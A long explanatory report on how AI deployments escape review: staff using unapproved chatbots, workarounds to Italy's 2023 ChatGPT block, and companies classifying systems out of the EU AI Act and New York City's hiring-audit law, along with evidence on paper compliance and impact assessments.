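The survey cannot show how common such use was. A polling company invited 557 eligible physicians from its panel and received 357 complete answers, but a screening question had excluded anyone who did not use AI at work. The survey also counted image recognition and triage systems as AI, so some of the 357 may have used only approved tools. None of its open questions asked whether an employer had banned or permitted anything.

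Petersson and colleagues concluded that physicians used shadow AI mainly because they lacked approved tools, and that restrictions might increase informal use. The first conclusion fits many of the answers, although physicians who experimented out of curiosity or programmed their own tools might have done so even with approved tools. They inferred the second from theories about professional work, in which doctors expect to judge for themselves what is best for a patient. The survey did not compare physicians under strict and lenient rules.

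The uses also differ legally. European medical device law covers diagnosis with an uncertified tool, whereas asking a chatbot to simplify a letter is mainly a matter for the employer's own rules. A single figure for shadow AI in medicine would combine the two. The physicians also worried that younger colleagues might rely on AI and never develop clinical judgement, a risk that certifying the tools would not remove.

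More recent evidence comes from organisations that run essential services. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people, mostly executives or senior managers, at 27 communications, energy and water companies and public bodies between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. Its users included administrators with special access to computer systems, and one interviewee had used it to prepare a technical report.

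Staff mainly used unapproved AI to draft and summarise documents, look up regulations and get help with code. The interviewees valued the time it saved, and many saw the practice as a reasonable response to pressure at work. They knew of no staff secretly running AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and had seen no major incidents.

Smaller incidents were frequent at some organisations. At one, software that monitors for confidential data leaving the network raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. At others, staff had uploaded engineering drawings, draft submissions to regulators and code that contained personal information. Some interviewees called the incidents benign, and one said their organisation had not seen enough risk to justify drastic action.

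That is less reassuring than it sounds, because an alert shows only that data left the network, not that an employee copied a chatbot's mistake into a maintenance plan. The interviewees were also describing what they had noticed or heard from others, and frontline staff might have reported uses that managers didn't know about.

### Why the figures vary so much

Estimates of AI use at work range from about a quarter to more than 80%, partly because they measure different things. The lower figure comes from the British survey of family doctors in January 2025, which covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The higher one, from the American Medical Association in 2026, covered AI more broadly. Both counted use whether or not an employer had approved it, so neither gives a rate of shadow AI.

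One manager interviewed for the Australian study guessed that 80 or 90% of staff at a single organisation used shadow AI. The finding that 26 of the 27 organisations had some shadow AI is more reliable, but it doesn't show how many of their employees used it.

Even in one workplace, different definitions can produce the whole range. Suppose 500 of an employer's 1,000 staff use AI. Of these, 250 use personal accounts, 150 use only the approved tool but for purposes nobody has assessed, and 100 keep to approved tools and purposes.

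| What a survey counts | Result |
|---|---:|
| Staff with a personal account, as a share of all staff | 25% |
| Staff with a personal account, as a share of AI users | 50% |
| Staff with any unreviewed use, as a share of AI users | 80% |

All three results are correct, and a headline could describe any of them as the rate of shadow AI.

A larger sample does not correct for employees misreporting their unapproved AI use. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 2025, enough to make random error small. But employees can report unapproved use accurately only if they know what their employer has approved, and many don't. Some may also be reluctant to admit breaking a rule. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring software need particular care, since those companies benefit from a high figure and their customers may differ from other employers.

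Harm is similarly hard to measure. IBM has reported higher costs for data breaches that involve shadow AI, but shadow AI may not be the cause. An organisation that keeps poor track of its software may have more shadow AI and also take longer to notice an intruder, and the delay makes a breach more expensive whether or not staff were using AI.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. It lifted the block late that month, after OpenAI responded. The block was sudden and affected only one country, so researchers could compare Italians with people elsewhere who still had access. This makes it the closest thing to a natural experiment on restricting AI.

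Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, examined over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared activity on the last Monday and Tuesday before the block with the first Monday and Tuesday after it. They subtracted the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy, so that anything affecting all three countries would cancel out.

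They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% over those two business days and then recovered. That figure measures only the chance that a programmer published a software release, a version of a program packaged for other people to download, on a given day. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance averaged about 2.4%, and the block lowered it by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of coding activity showed no statistically significant change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

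Italians also became more interested in ways around the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make an internet user appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher than Kreitmeir and Raschky's model predicted from searches in other European Union countries, on an index with a maximum of 100. The difference averaged 21 points over the week. The researchers also found that use of unlisted entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%. These are harder to block than Tor's ordinary entry points, whose use barely changed.

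A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found a different effect on productivity. It covered more than 36,000 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison and used nine measures of work. Less experienced programmers, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce any output on a given day during the first two business days. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, but over a slightly longer period they resolved fewer of the problems listed for their projects.

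Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code that took time to fix. They also write that the new figures confirm the earlier result on software releases, but the estimated fall is much smaller, at about 0.3 percentage points among experienced users and almost nothing among the less experienced. The new sample was not limited to people who listed an organisation, which may explain some of the difference.

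The two papers therefore do not support a simple claim that the ban halved programmers' output. They agree more closely about bypassing, although the 2024 paper calls that evidence tentative. Interest in bypass tools rose sharply within one working day of the block, so at least some people looked for ways around it.

The number of people who bypassed the block this way is unknown. People who searched for a VPN may not have used one, and the search and Tor figures cover whole countries, so they cannot show whether the programmers on GitHub were among those bypassing the block. Some ChatGPT users may have switched to another chatbot or waited for the block to end. Nobody can calculate a displacement share without knowing how many people did each of these things.

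The return to normal output also doesn't prove that programmers bypassed the block. In 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky took the quick recovery as a sign that they had. In 2024, they offered bypassing as one possible reason why beginners' gains shrank after two days. Bypassing could explain both, since it would undo any effect of the block, good or bad. But programmers might also have recovered by going back to the methods they used before ChatGPT, which had been public for only about four months.

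A national block also differs from an employer's approval process. Employees can often get around an office network's block on a chatbot by using a phone, which is easier than setting up a VPN, but their employer can discipline them for it. The 2024 paper notes that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their equipment, so people may have bypassed the national block mainly on private devices and home networks. If so, the block moved some AI use from computers that employers could monitor to devices they couldn't, which would be displacement in the strict sense. The paper has no data on devices to test this.

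The result for beginners is also a reason to measure benefits rather than rely on users' reports, because a programmer may feel that a chatbot saves time without counting the hours spent correcting its errors. The result is not evidence that today's users are mistaken, since it concerns ChatGPT as it was in spring 2023 and later models are far better at writing code.

### Whether strict rules cause hidden use

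Strict rules are only one possible cause of unapproved AI use. If they were the main cause, unapproved use should grow after an organisation introduces them and be more common where they are stricter. If people use chatbots because they are convenient, the use should start before there are any rules and continue under lenient ones. If staff lack a suitable tool, unapproved use should fall when the employer supplies one. If staff fear that colleagues will think less of them for using AI, they are likely to hide their use of approved tools as well.

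The timing suggests that staff use unapproved AI for convenience. Interviewees in the Australian study said that shadow AI came before both company policies and approved tools, and that staff were already in the habit of using ChatGPT when the rules arrived. It was also common at organisations that preferred monitoring and education to blocking. Much of this use would have existed without review, so review does not cover that risk but did not displace it either.

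A lack of adequate tools also partly explains unapproved use. Interviewees described databases from the 1980s and approved software that could not handle their data. Many organisations had since supplied Microsoft Copilot or another approved assistant, and their managers believed this reduced risk. But staff kept using public chatbots where the approved tool seemed inadequate. The study has no counts of use before and after the change.

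A workplace may lack an approved AI tool because of its review process. One interviewee worked in a regulated industry whose five-year planning cycles were too slow to take up a new technology. Such a process can push AI use onto personal accounts while employees wait for an approved tool. Elsewhere the obstacle was money, since an approved tool costs more than a free chatbot, and quicker review would not have helped. A survey that records only "no approved tool available" does not distinguish slow review from cost.

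The only organisation in the study with no known shadow AI had one of the strictest policies. It had blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. This is some evidence against the view that bans merely lead staff to hide their AI use, but it is not conclusive. The block may have worked, or staff may have switched to using AI on their phones, where the organisation could not see it.

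Several interviewees elsewhere expected a ban to have the second effect. One pointed out that an employee can always photograph the screen, and another said that once staff moved to personal devices, managers could no longer see them using AI or talk to them about it. These are the opinions of people who deal with the problem, but none of them had measured what happened after a ban.

The same interviews allow only a rough comparison between policies, because each organisation chose its own. An organisation with cautious staff might block chatbots early and also have little demand for them. Another might tighten its rules after discovering a lot of shadow AI, and the strict rules would then seem to have caused the use that prompted them.

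There is less evidence about fear of judgement. At some of the Australian organisations, enthusiastic executives had made staff feel free to experiment, which suggests little stigma there. At another, employees built their own AI tools for searching documents, and managers found out only when the employees wanted to share them. The employees may have feared being stopped, or they may have had nothing worth showing until then. Senior managers are in a poor position to tell, since they are among the last people a nervous employee would confide in.

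The evidence suggests that rules affect where and how openly people use AI more than whether they start. This could still matter for safety. An employee who moves from a monitored work computer to a phone may ask the same questions, but the employer loses the alerts that would have revealed a leak and the chance to correct a bad habit. Some people presumably stop using chatbots when their employer forbids it, but we learn little about them from interviews about shadow AI.

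### AI features that arrive in approved software

Staff sometimes use unreviewed AI without bypassing any approval process. Interviewees in the Australian study complained that suppliers switched on AI features in software their organisations had already approved, sometimes mentioning it only in small print. Employees then tried out the new features before the security team had examined them. One interviewee said that suppliers also changed the underlying model whenever they liked.

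These features can defeat a safeguard that still appears to be working. Access controls determine which files an employee may open, but an AI assistant can combine information from many files. One interviewee gave the example of an analysis that revealed what a colleague earned, using only data the employee had permission to see. The access controls had worked as designed, but nobody had planned for what AI could infer from the permitted data.

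The supplier has changed the software since the organisation assessed it. The resulting risk is not covered unless a supplier used an update to avoid a fresh assessment, and no interviewee accused a supplier of that.

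## Deployments defined or classified out of review

Companies can also take an AI system out of review openly and lawfully. Any rule that requires review must define what it covers, and a company can often design or describe its system to fall outside that definition, though the system may do the same work as before. Unlike an employee who hides a chatbot, the company has broken no rule, so the threat of a penalty gives it no reason to submit the system for review.

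Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for ways companies could do this under the European Union's AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties for AI according to its risk. They included only conduct that is lawful, runs against the Act's intent and saves the company something. They cite estimates that compliance may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs, so the savings could be large.

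### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues group the openings into three tiers: a law's scope, its exemptions and the categories that decide how strictly it applies.

A company that escapes a law's scope has no duties under it. According to Yew and colleagues, seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead, which gave them unregulated plants with similar qualities. Some of these crops would have existed without the rules, however, because breeders were irradiating seeds decades before anyone could engineer genes, and EU law exempts the older methods because of their long safety record. An AI company might try to avoid regulation in a similar way by wrapping a model in conventional rule-based software and arguing that the whole product is traditional software, which the Act does not cover.

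Exemptions free a company from some or all of a law's duties even when its work falls within the law's subject matter. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under the scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules. The AI Act exempts systems that a developer builds and uses solely for research. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could label commercial work as research and let the resulting data or models end up in its products. The Act also exempts some open-source AI, but not high-risk systems.

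When a law treats some categories of product more strictly than others, companies have a reason to fit their products into the looser category. Chrysler designed a small car for 2001 so that it counted as a light truck, which faced looser environmental requirements than a passenger car. Under the AI Act, a system intended for education can be classified as high-risk, which brings heavy duties. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer might instead present the same product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools.

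Most of these AI cases are hypotheses. Yew and colleagues say there is little documentation so far of companies doing this under the Act, so they rely on precedents involving crops, whales and cars. Those precedents make the behaviour plausible but cannot show how common it will be. Courts may also reject an interpretation that would exempt a company from a law. Google once argued that an Illinois law on biometric data did not apply to it because the processing took place on remote servers, but the court refused to dismiss the case.

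### Who decides what is high-risk

The AI Act lets the companies it regulates make one of its most important classifications, whether a system is high-risk. An annex lists sensitive uses of AI, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. A system intended for a listed use is normally high-risk, so its provider, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible.

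Article 6(3) lets the provider conclude that a listed system is not high-risk after all, because it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
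- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people, for instance by predicting how well they would perform in a job, is always high-risk.

In recruitment, a tool that finds duplicate applications should qualify for the exemption, and a tool that ranks applicants by predicted performance should not. A tool that summarises each application for a recruiter is harder to classify. Its supplier could call the summary preparatory work, but an applicant may be rejected because the summary left out a qualification.

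The supplier classifies the system first, and no outsider has to agree before the product goes on sale. The supplier must write down its assessment beforehand, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request. If the authority finds that the supplier misclassified the system to escape the rules, it can impose a fine.

Self-classification removes little outside scrutiny before sale, because the Act already lets providers assess their own compliance for most listed uses other than biometrics. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) mainly escapes duties and the penalties for neglecting them.

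### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty for systems that use this exemption. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends the AI Act but keeps this duty, and calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Parliament adopted the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

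Under the amendments, providers no longer have to include in the database entry a summary of why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or a list of the countries where it is available. They must still state its purpose and which of the four conditions they rely on. A journalist could therefore learn that a provider calls its summarising tool "preparatory", but not why. An authority can still ask for the full assessment, but without the summary it has less information to help it choose which assessments to request. The change saves the provider little work, since it must write the full assessment anyway.

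The Omnibus also postpones the high-risk rules. They start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Article 6 follows the same timetable, so nobody can yet count how many providers will use or misuse the exemption. The law firm Paul Weiss reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on classification.

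The later dates create another way to stay outside the rules. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that selling a single unit in time exempts later copies of the same model. A supplier could therefore rush a hiring tool onto the market in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged. The supplier would then have a reason to delay any major redesign, even one that made the tool safer.

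Another amendment narrows the term "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product is high-risk. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger health or safety. The provider determines the intended purpose, so it could avoid the first test through careful wording. The second test depends on what happens when the component fails, so the provider would have to change the product to avoid it.

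### New York City's hiring law

New York City has already tried letting companies decide whether a rule covers them. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) regulates automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool must get an independent bias audit of it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

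The audit must cover sex and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's, called the impact ratio, is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio far below 0.8 and still comply, but a rejected applicant might use the published figure in a lawsuit.

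The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a tool's score, 30% to a recruiter's rating and 30% to a written test. The tool is covered because its score outweighs every other criterion. If the employer changes the weights to 35%, 35% and 30%, the tool is no longer covered, though it is the same software with the same biases. Its influence may not change in practice. If recruiters see the score first and copy it into their own rating, the tool determines 70% of the result under both sets of weights.

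The law firm Fisher Phillips writes that employers whose human managers play the predominant role "can properly note that they are not covered". It also describes proposed state laws that would close this gap.

### What a missing audit means

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 for the documents that the law requires. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each site. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit.

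Only 5% of the employers had visibly complied, but the other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply. Or it may be breaking the law, for example because it does not know the law exists or is withholding a bad audit. A student may also have missed a report buried deep in a website.

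Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives it, which an applicant cannot see. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and the law gives applicants no formal way to challenge an employer's reading of it. The 18 audit reports the students found would mean complete compliance if only those 18 employers used covered tools, but 10% compliance if 180 employers did.

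The employers' replies support several of these explanations. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise found employers avoiding the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Their applicants may now face a biased recruiter instead of a biased algorithm, and no law requires an audit of recruiters' decisions.

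A companion study also found signs of breaches. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to publish them. Auditors also said that many tools on the market had impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. Employers with good results were probably more willing to publish, so the public record makes hiring tools look fairer than they are.

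Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, until November 2024, and still found only 44 reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, while an industry report found that more than 98% use software to manage job applications. The difference between these figures does not measure lawbreaking, because some of that software only stores applications and not all of these companies hire in New York City.

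Some of the risk in this gap is displaced, and some was never covered by the law. An employer displaced the risk if it lowered a score's official weight to escape the audit while its recruiters kept following the score. An employer that had always given the score a modest weight changed nothing in response to the law, so its risk is of the second kind. Nobody has measured how many employers fall into each group, and an applicant could not tell them apart.

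### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review calling New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had examined 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, concerning matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and where employers had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The agency had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, which also reports that the agency received two complaints in two years.

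All 32 companies had published audits. The comparison therefore shows that the agency checked the visible documents poorly, but it provides no evidence about employers that had declared that the law did not apply to them.

The agency relied mainly on complaints, which were hard to make. Most of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Applicants also have little reason to complain if they don't know that a tool scored them. The Comptroller found that the agency had the power to investigate on its own initiative but rarely used it, although Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give it no such power.

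The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because an observer who cannot tell a breach from a lawful interpretation of the rules would see little evidence of breaches even if they were common. The agency agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better checks of published audits. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about.

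This combination could backfire. Closer checks of published audits make publishing less attractive, while an employer that says the law doesn't apply to it is no more likely to be caught than before, so the route-choice model predicts that more employers will leave review. General enforcement may counteract this. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive enforcement now that the agency has more money and staff. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

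### Human reviewers who change little

Both the New York City law and Article 6(3) treat a system more leniently if a person makes the real decision. This is sensible when the person exercises judgement, but it also lets a company avoid review by adding someone who approves whatever the system recommends.

A company might argue that a system which only advises people has no autonomy and so is not an AI system under the EU AI Act. Or it might run the system outside the EU, have an employee there read the output and send a decision to Europe, and claim that only the employee's decision reached the EU. Yew and colleagues call a person used in this way a human "veneer". The Act's preamble partly addresses the second argument by extending the rules to foreign systems whose output the provider or user intends for use in the EU. A court would still have to decide whether the decision was the system's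 output or the employee's.

People tend to rely too much on automated advice, as some of the nurses with barcode scanners did, and the approval record may not reveal this. If a reviewer accepts 99% of a tool's recommendations, the reviewer may be approving them unread, or the tool may be right 99% of the time. Someone would have to check a sample of cases independently to find out.

American medical law has a more demanding version of this test. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical decision software from the Food and Drug Administration's medical device rules if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines, and must give its recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation,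 so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

Adding a doctor does not by itself exempt software from device regulation. A program that reads X-rays is still a device even if a radiologist checks every result, and so is a program whose reasoning the doctor cannot examine. But the test depends on what the maker intends and what the doctor is able to review, so software stays exempt even if a doctor with four minutes per patient accepts its recommendation without looking at the basis. Yew and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price that makers can sometimes avoid device regulation by placing a medical professional at the end of the process.

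The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, which gave makers a reason to pad a correct answer with inferior alternatives. Under the new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This removes the incentive to pad, but a doctor who sees a single answer has less to compare it with, so it matters more whether the doctor examines the basis for it.

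### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers sometimes use a number in place of a judgement about risk. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train it. These are the basic calculations that computers perform, and their total is a measure of computing power, or compute. For a common type of language model, a rule of thumb is

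training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, training would take about 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold, even if the model were no more dangerous.

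Yew and colleagues describe several ways to stay below the compute threshold. A developer can build a smaller model that performs as well as a larger one, or use a large model's outputs to help train a small one (distillation). It can also spread training across many devices, which makes the total compute hard to measure and gives the developer an excuse for not knowing it. Developers can therefore game compute as a proxy for risk, just as householders could game the count of doors and windows in Scott's example of a French tax.

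The Act partly limits these routes. Under its preamble, compute that a developer spends on fine-tuning a model or generating synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. But the threshold covers only training, and a model may also become more capable if its user lets it compute for longer on each question.

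A capable model can fall below the threshold without avoision. Developers want cheaper training whether or not anyone regulates them, and a more efficient method can bring a powerful model under the threshold even if the developer did not intend to escape the rules. The rules do not cover the risk from such a model, but that risk is displaced only if the developer would otherwise have trained above the threshold, which readers cannot tell from a published compute figure.

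Regulators have practical reasons to accept such a crude measure. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but testers can measure the model's abilities only once it exists. The threshold also spares small developers from proving that their models are harmless.

### The case for exemptions

A law without exemptions would make reviewers spend time on tools that find duplicate applications or correct spelling. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component because the old definition risked extending the high-risk category "beyond what is justified". They also delayed the rules, partly because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed were not ready.

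Exempting minor systems from review can reduce total harm, as an invented example shows. Suppose reviewers have 200 working days for 100 systems. Without review, 90 of the systems would cause 1 unit of harm each and the other ten would cause 30 each, or 390 in total. If the reviewers spend two days on every system and this prevents a tenth of the harm, 351 units remain. If they exempt the 90 minor systems and spend 20 days on each of the other ten, and this halves the harm from those ten, 240 units remain.

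Self-classification can erode this gain, because the makers of dangerous systems may claim the exemption too. Each dangerous system that escapes review adds 15 units of harm. If seven of the ten escape, total harm is 345, still slightly less than if the reviewers had hurried through everything. If eight escape, it is 360, and the exemption has made matters worse. An exemption can therefore reduce harm despite considerable misuse when thorough review is much better than quick review. Less misuse is enough to cancel the benefit when the two are similar, or when one missed system could cause a disaster.

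Lawmakers can make an exemption harder to abuse by basing it on facts that the company cannot easily redescribe. Wright and colleagues propose that New York City's law should cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers could then no longer escape the law by adjusting the official weights, and a missing audit would be easier to interpret. But the law would also cover employers who barely look at the score, and auditors would have to test those employers' tools too.

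## Paper compliance and incomplete registers

Paper compliance means producing the required documents without reducing the risk they describe. An AI system can go through every required step of review this way without becoming any safer. Reviewers who work from documents see a description of each safeguard, but someone else has to make the safeguard work. Paper compliance is harder to notice than a missing audit because the reviewer has received everything they asked for.

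### Making work auditable

In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published 1997), the accounting professor Michael Power traced the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors cannot sit in on every lesson or operation, and often lack the expertise to judge one, so they check the organisation's own controls, such as its policies, targets and sign-offs. Organisations respond by building controls that are easy to check. According to LSE, where Power teaches, organisations introduced numerical performance measures to make themselves "auditable". An audit of these controls may reassure people about work that the auditor never examined.

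Suppose a hospital committee asks every AI project for a plan to monitor errors. A team can write one in a day, and the committee can confirm in ten minutes that it names a responsible person and sets a date for each check. If the committee starts asking for minutes of monitoring meetings, the team will produce them, but the committee may still not know whether anyone looked at the errors.

Critics asked what keeps such effects going. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power points to the audit trail, which he says both records what an organisation does and helps to form it.

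Some research applies Power's idea without testing it. Cumming (2014), in *'The Audit Society' in action*, for example, assumes that performance assessment in Scotland's health service is evidence of the audit society. Surgery in Ontario provides a more direct test of whether good records mean safer work. From 2010, the province required hospitals to report publicly how often surgical teams completed a safety checklist, and hospitals reported that the teams almost always did. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

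The study shows that near-perfect compliance figures can accompany little measurable change in safety. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, and it doesn't show that teams ticked boxes without doing the checks. Many teams may already have been doing the checks before anyone asked for a form.

### When structures count as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how visible structures come to be accepted as proof of compliance. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but gave employers little guidance on how to show they had complied. Employers set up equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these as good practice, and judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman called them symbolic structures. They might reduce discrimination, but they could protect an employer legally whether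 or not they did.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the last step using more than a thousand federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly accepted such structures without asking whether they worked. The opinions are good evidence of how judges reasoned, but they cannot show how many of the employers were discriminating.

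The main objection to both accounts is that documentation can also improve practice. Someone who has to write down how a tool might fail may think of a failure they would otherwise have missed, and an investigator can later use a signed plan to check who promised what. When researchers introduced a surgical checklist at eight hospitals around the world and trained staff to use it, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the checklist caused the drop, but the contrast with Ontario suggests that the benefit of such a document depends heavily on how a hospital introduces it.

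Employment research also suggests that some diversity programmes are more effective than others. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and evaluations did little to increase the share of women and Black men in management. Making a particular person or committee responsible for the results brought the broadest increases, and also made the other programmes work better.

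Paper compliance does not always move risk. If a team files a monitoring plan and then ignores it, the risk may be the same as it would have been without review. But the review may have moved risk if writing the plan took time away from watching the ward, or if the approval led more people to rely on the tool.

### What impact assessments show

Canada has one of the most developed impact assessments for government AI, a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Federal departments must complete it before using a system that makes or supports administrative decisions about people. Answers about the project's risks produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four levels. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for reducing those risks, its risk score drops by 15%.

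This reduction can change what the department has to do. A system that scores 55% is at level III, where a person must make the final decision. The reduction lowers the score to about 47%, which is level II, where the system may decide without direct human involvement. On one question, a department earns points by answering that it will have a documented process for testing its data for bias, so it can earn them before it has tested anything.

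The scoring rewards real safeguards too, and departments must publish the results, so outsiders can challenge a doubtful answer. But when the Canadian Press examined the system in April 2024, it found only 18 public assessments, while Joanna Redden of Western University had counted 303 automated tools in Canadian government, almost all of them federal. Many of those tools may have needed no assessment, because they made no administrative decisions or predated the requirement. The comparison shows that few of the tools had a public assessment, but it doesn't show how many departments broke the rule, or that any moved a project to avoid it.

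In 2022, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police in Britain published a detailed record, including 46 risk factors, of a tool for grading the risk of future domestic abuse. The record said that an impact assessment would follow before the police began using the tool. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that the police had still not added one by 2025. The tool was on hold by then, but people could learn this only from other sources. The missing assessment may have put nobody at risk, and outsiders noticed it was missing only because the police had published their promise to add it.

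In the United States, federal agencies must report whether they have tested each deployed "high-impact" AI use, assessed its effects and given people a way to appeal. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information. An agency may have run a test and left the field blank, so the figure doesn't show how many uses lacked the safeguards themselves. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House budget office, makes the question about a completed impact assessment multiple choice, so an agency can answer "yes" without showing how good the assessment was.

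### How often hospitals test their models

Many American hospitals use predictive models to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of returning to hospital. A model can perform well on its developer's data and badly on a particular hospital's patients, so hospitals need to test it locally. According to MedTech Dive, a study led by Paige Nong, using a 2023 survey, found that 61% of hospitals with such models had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% had tested them for bias.

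A later federal report on the same survey series, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, separates hospitals that tested at least a few of their models from those that tested all or most.

| Share of hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tested any models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
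| Tested any models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |

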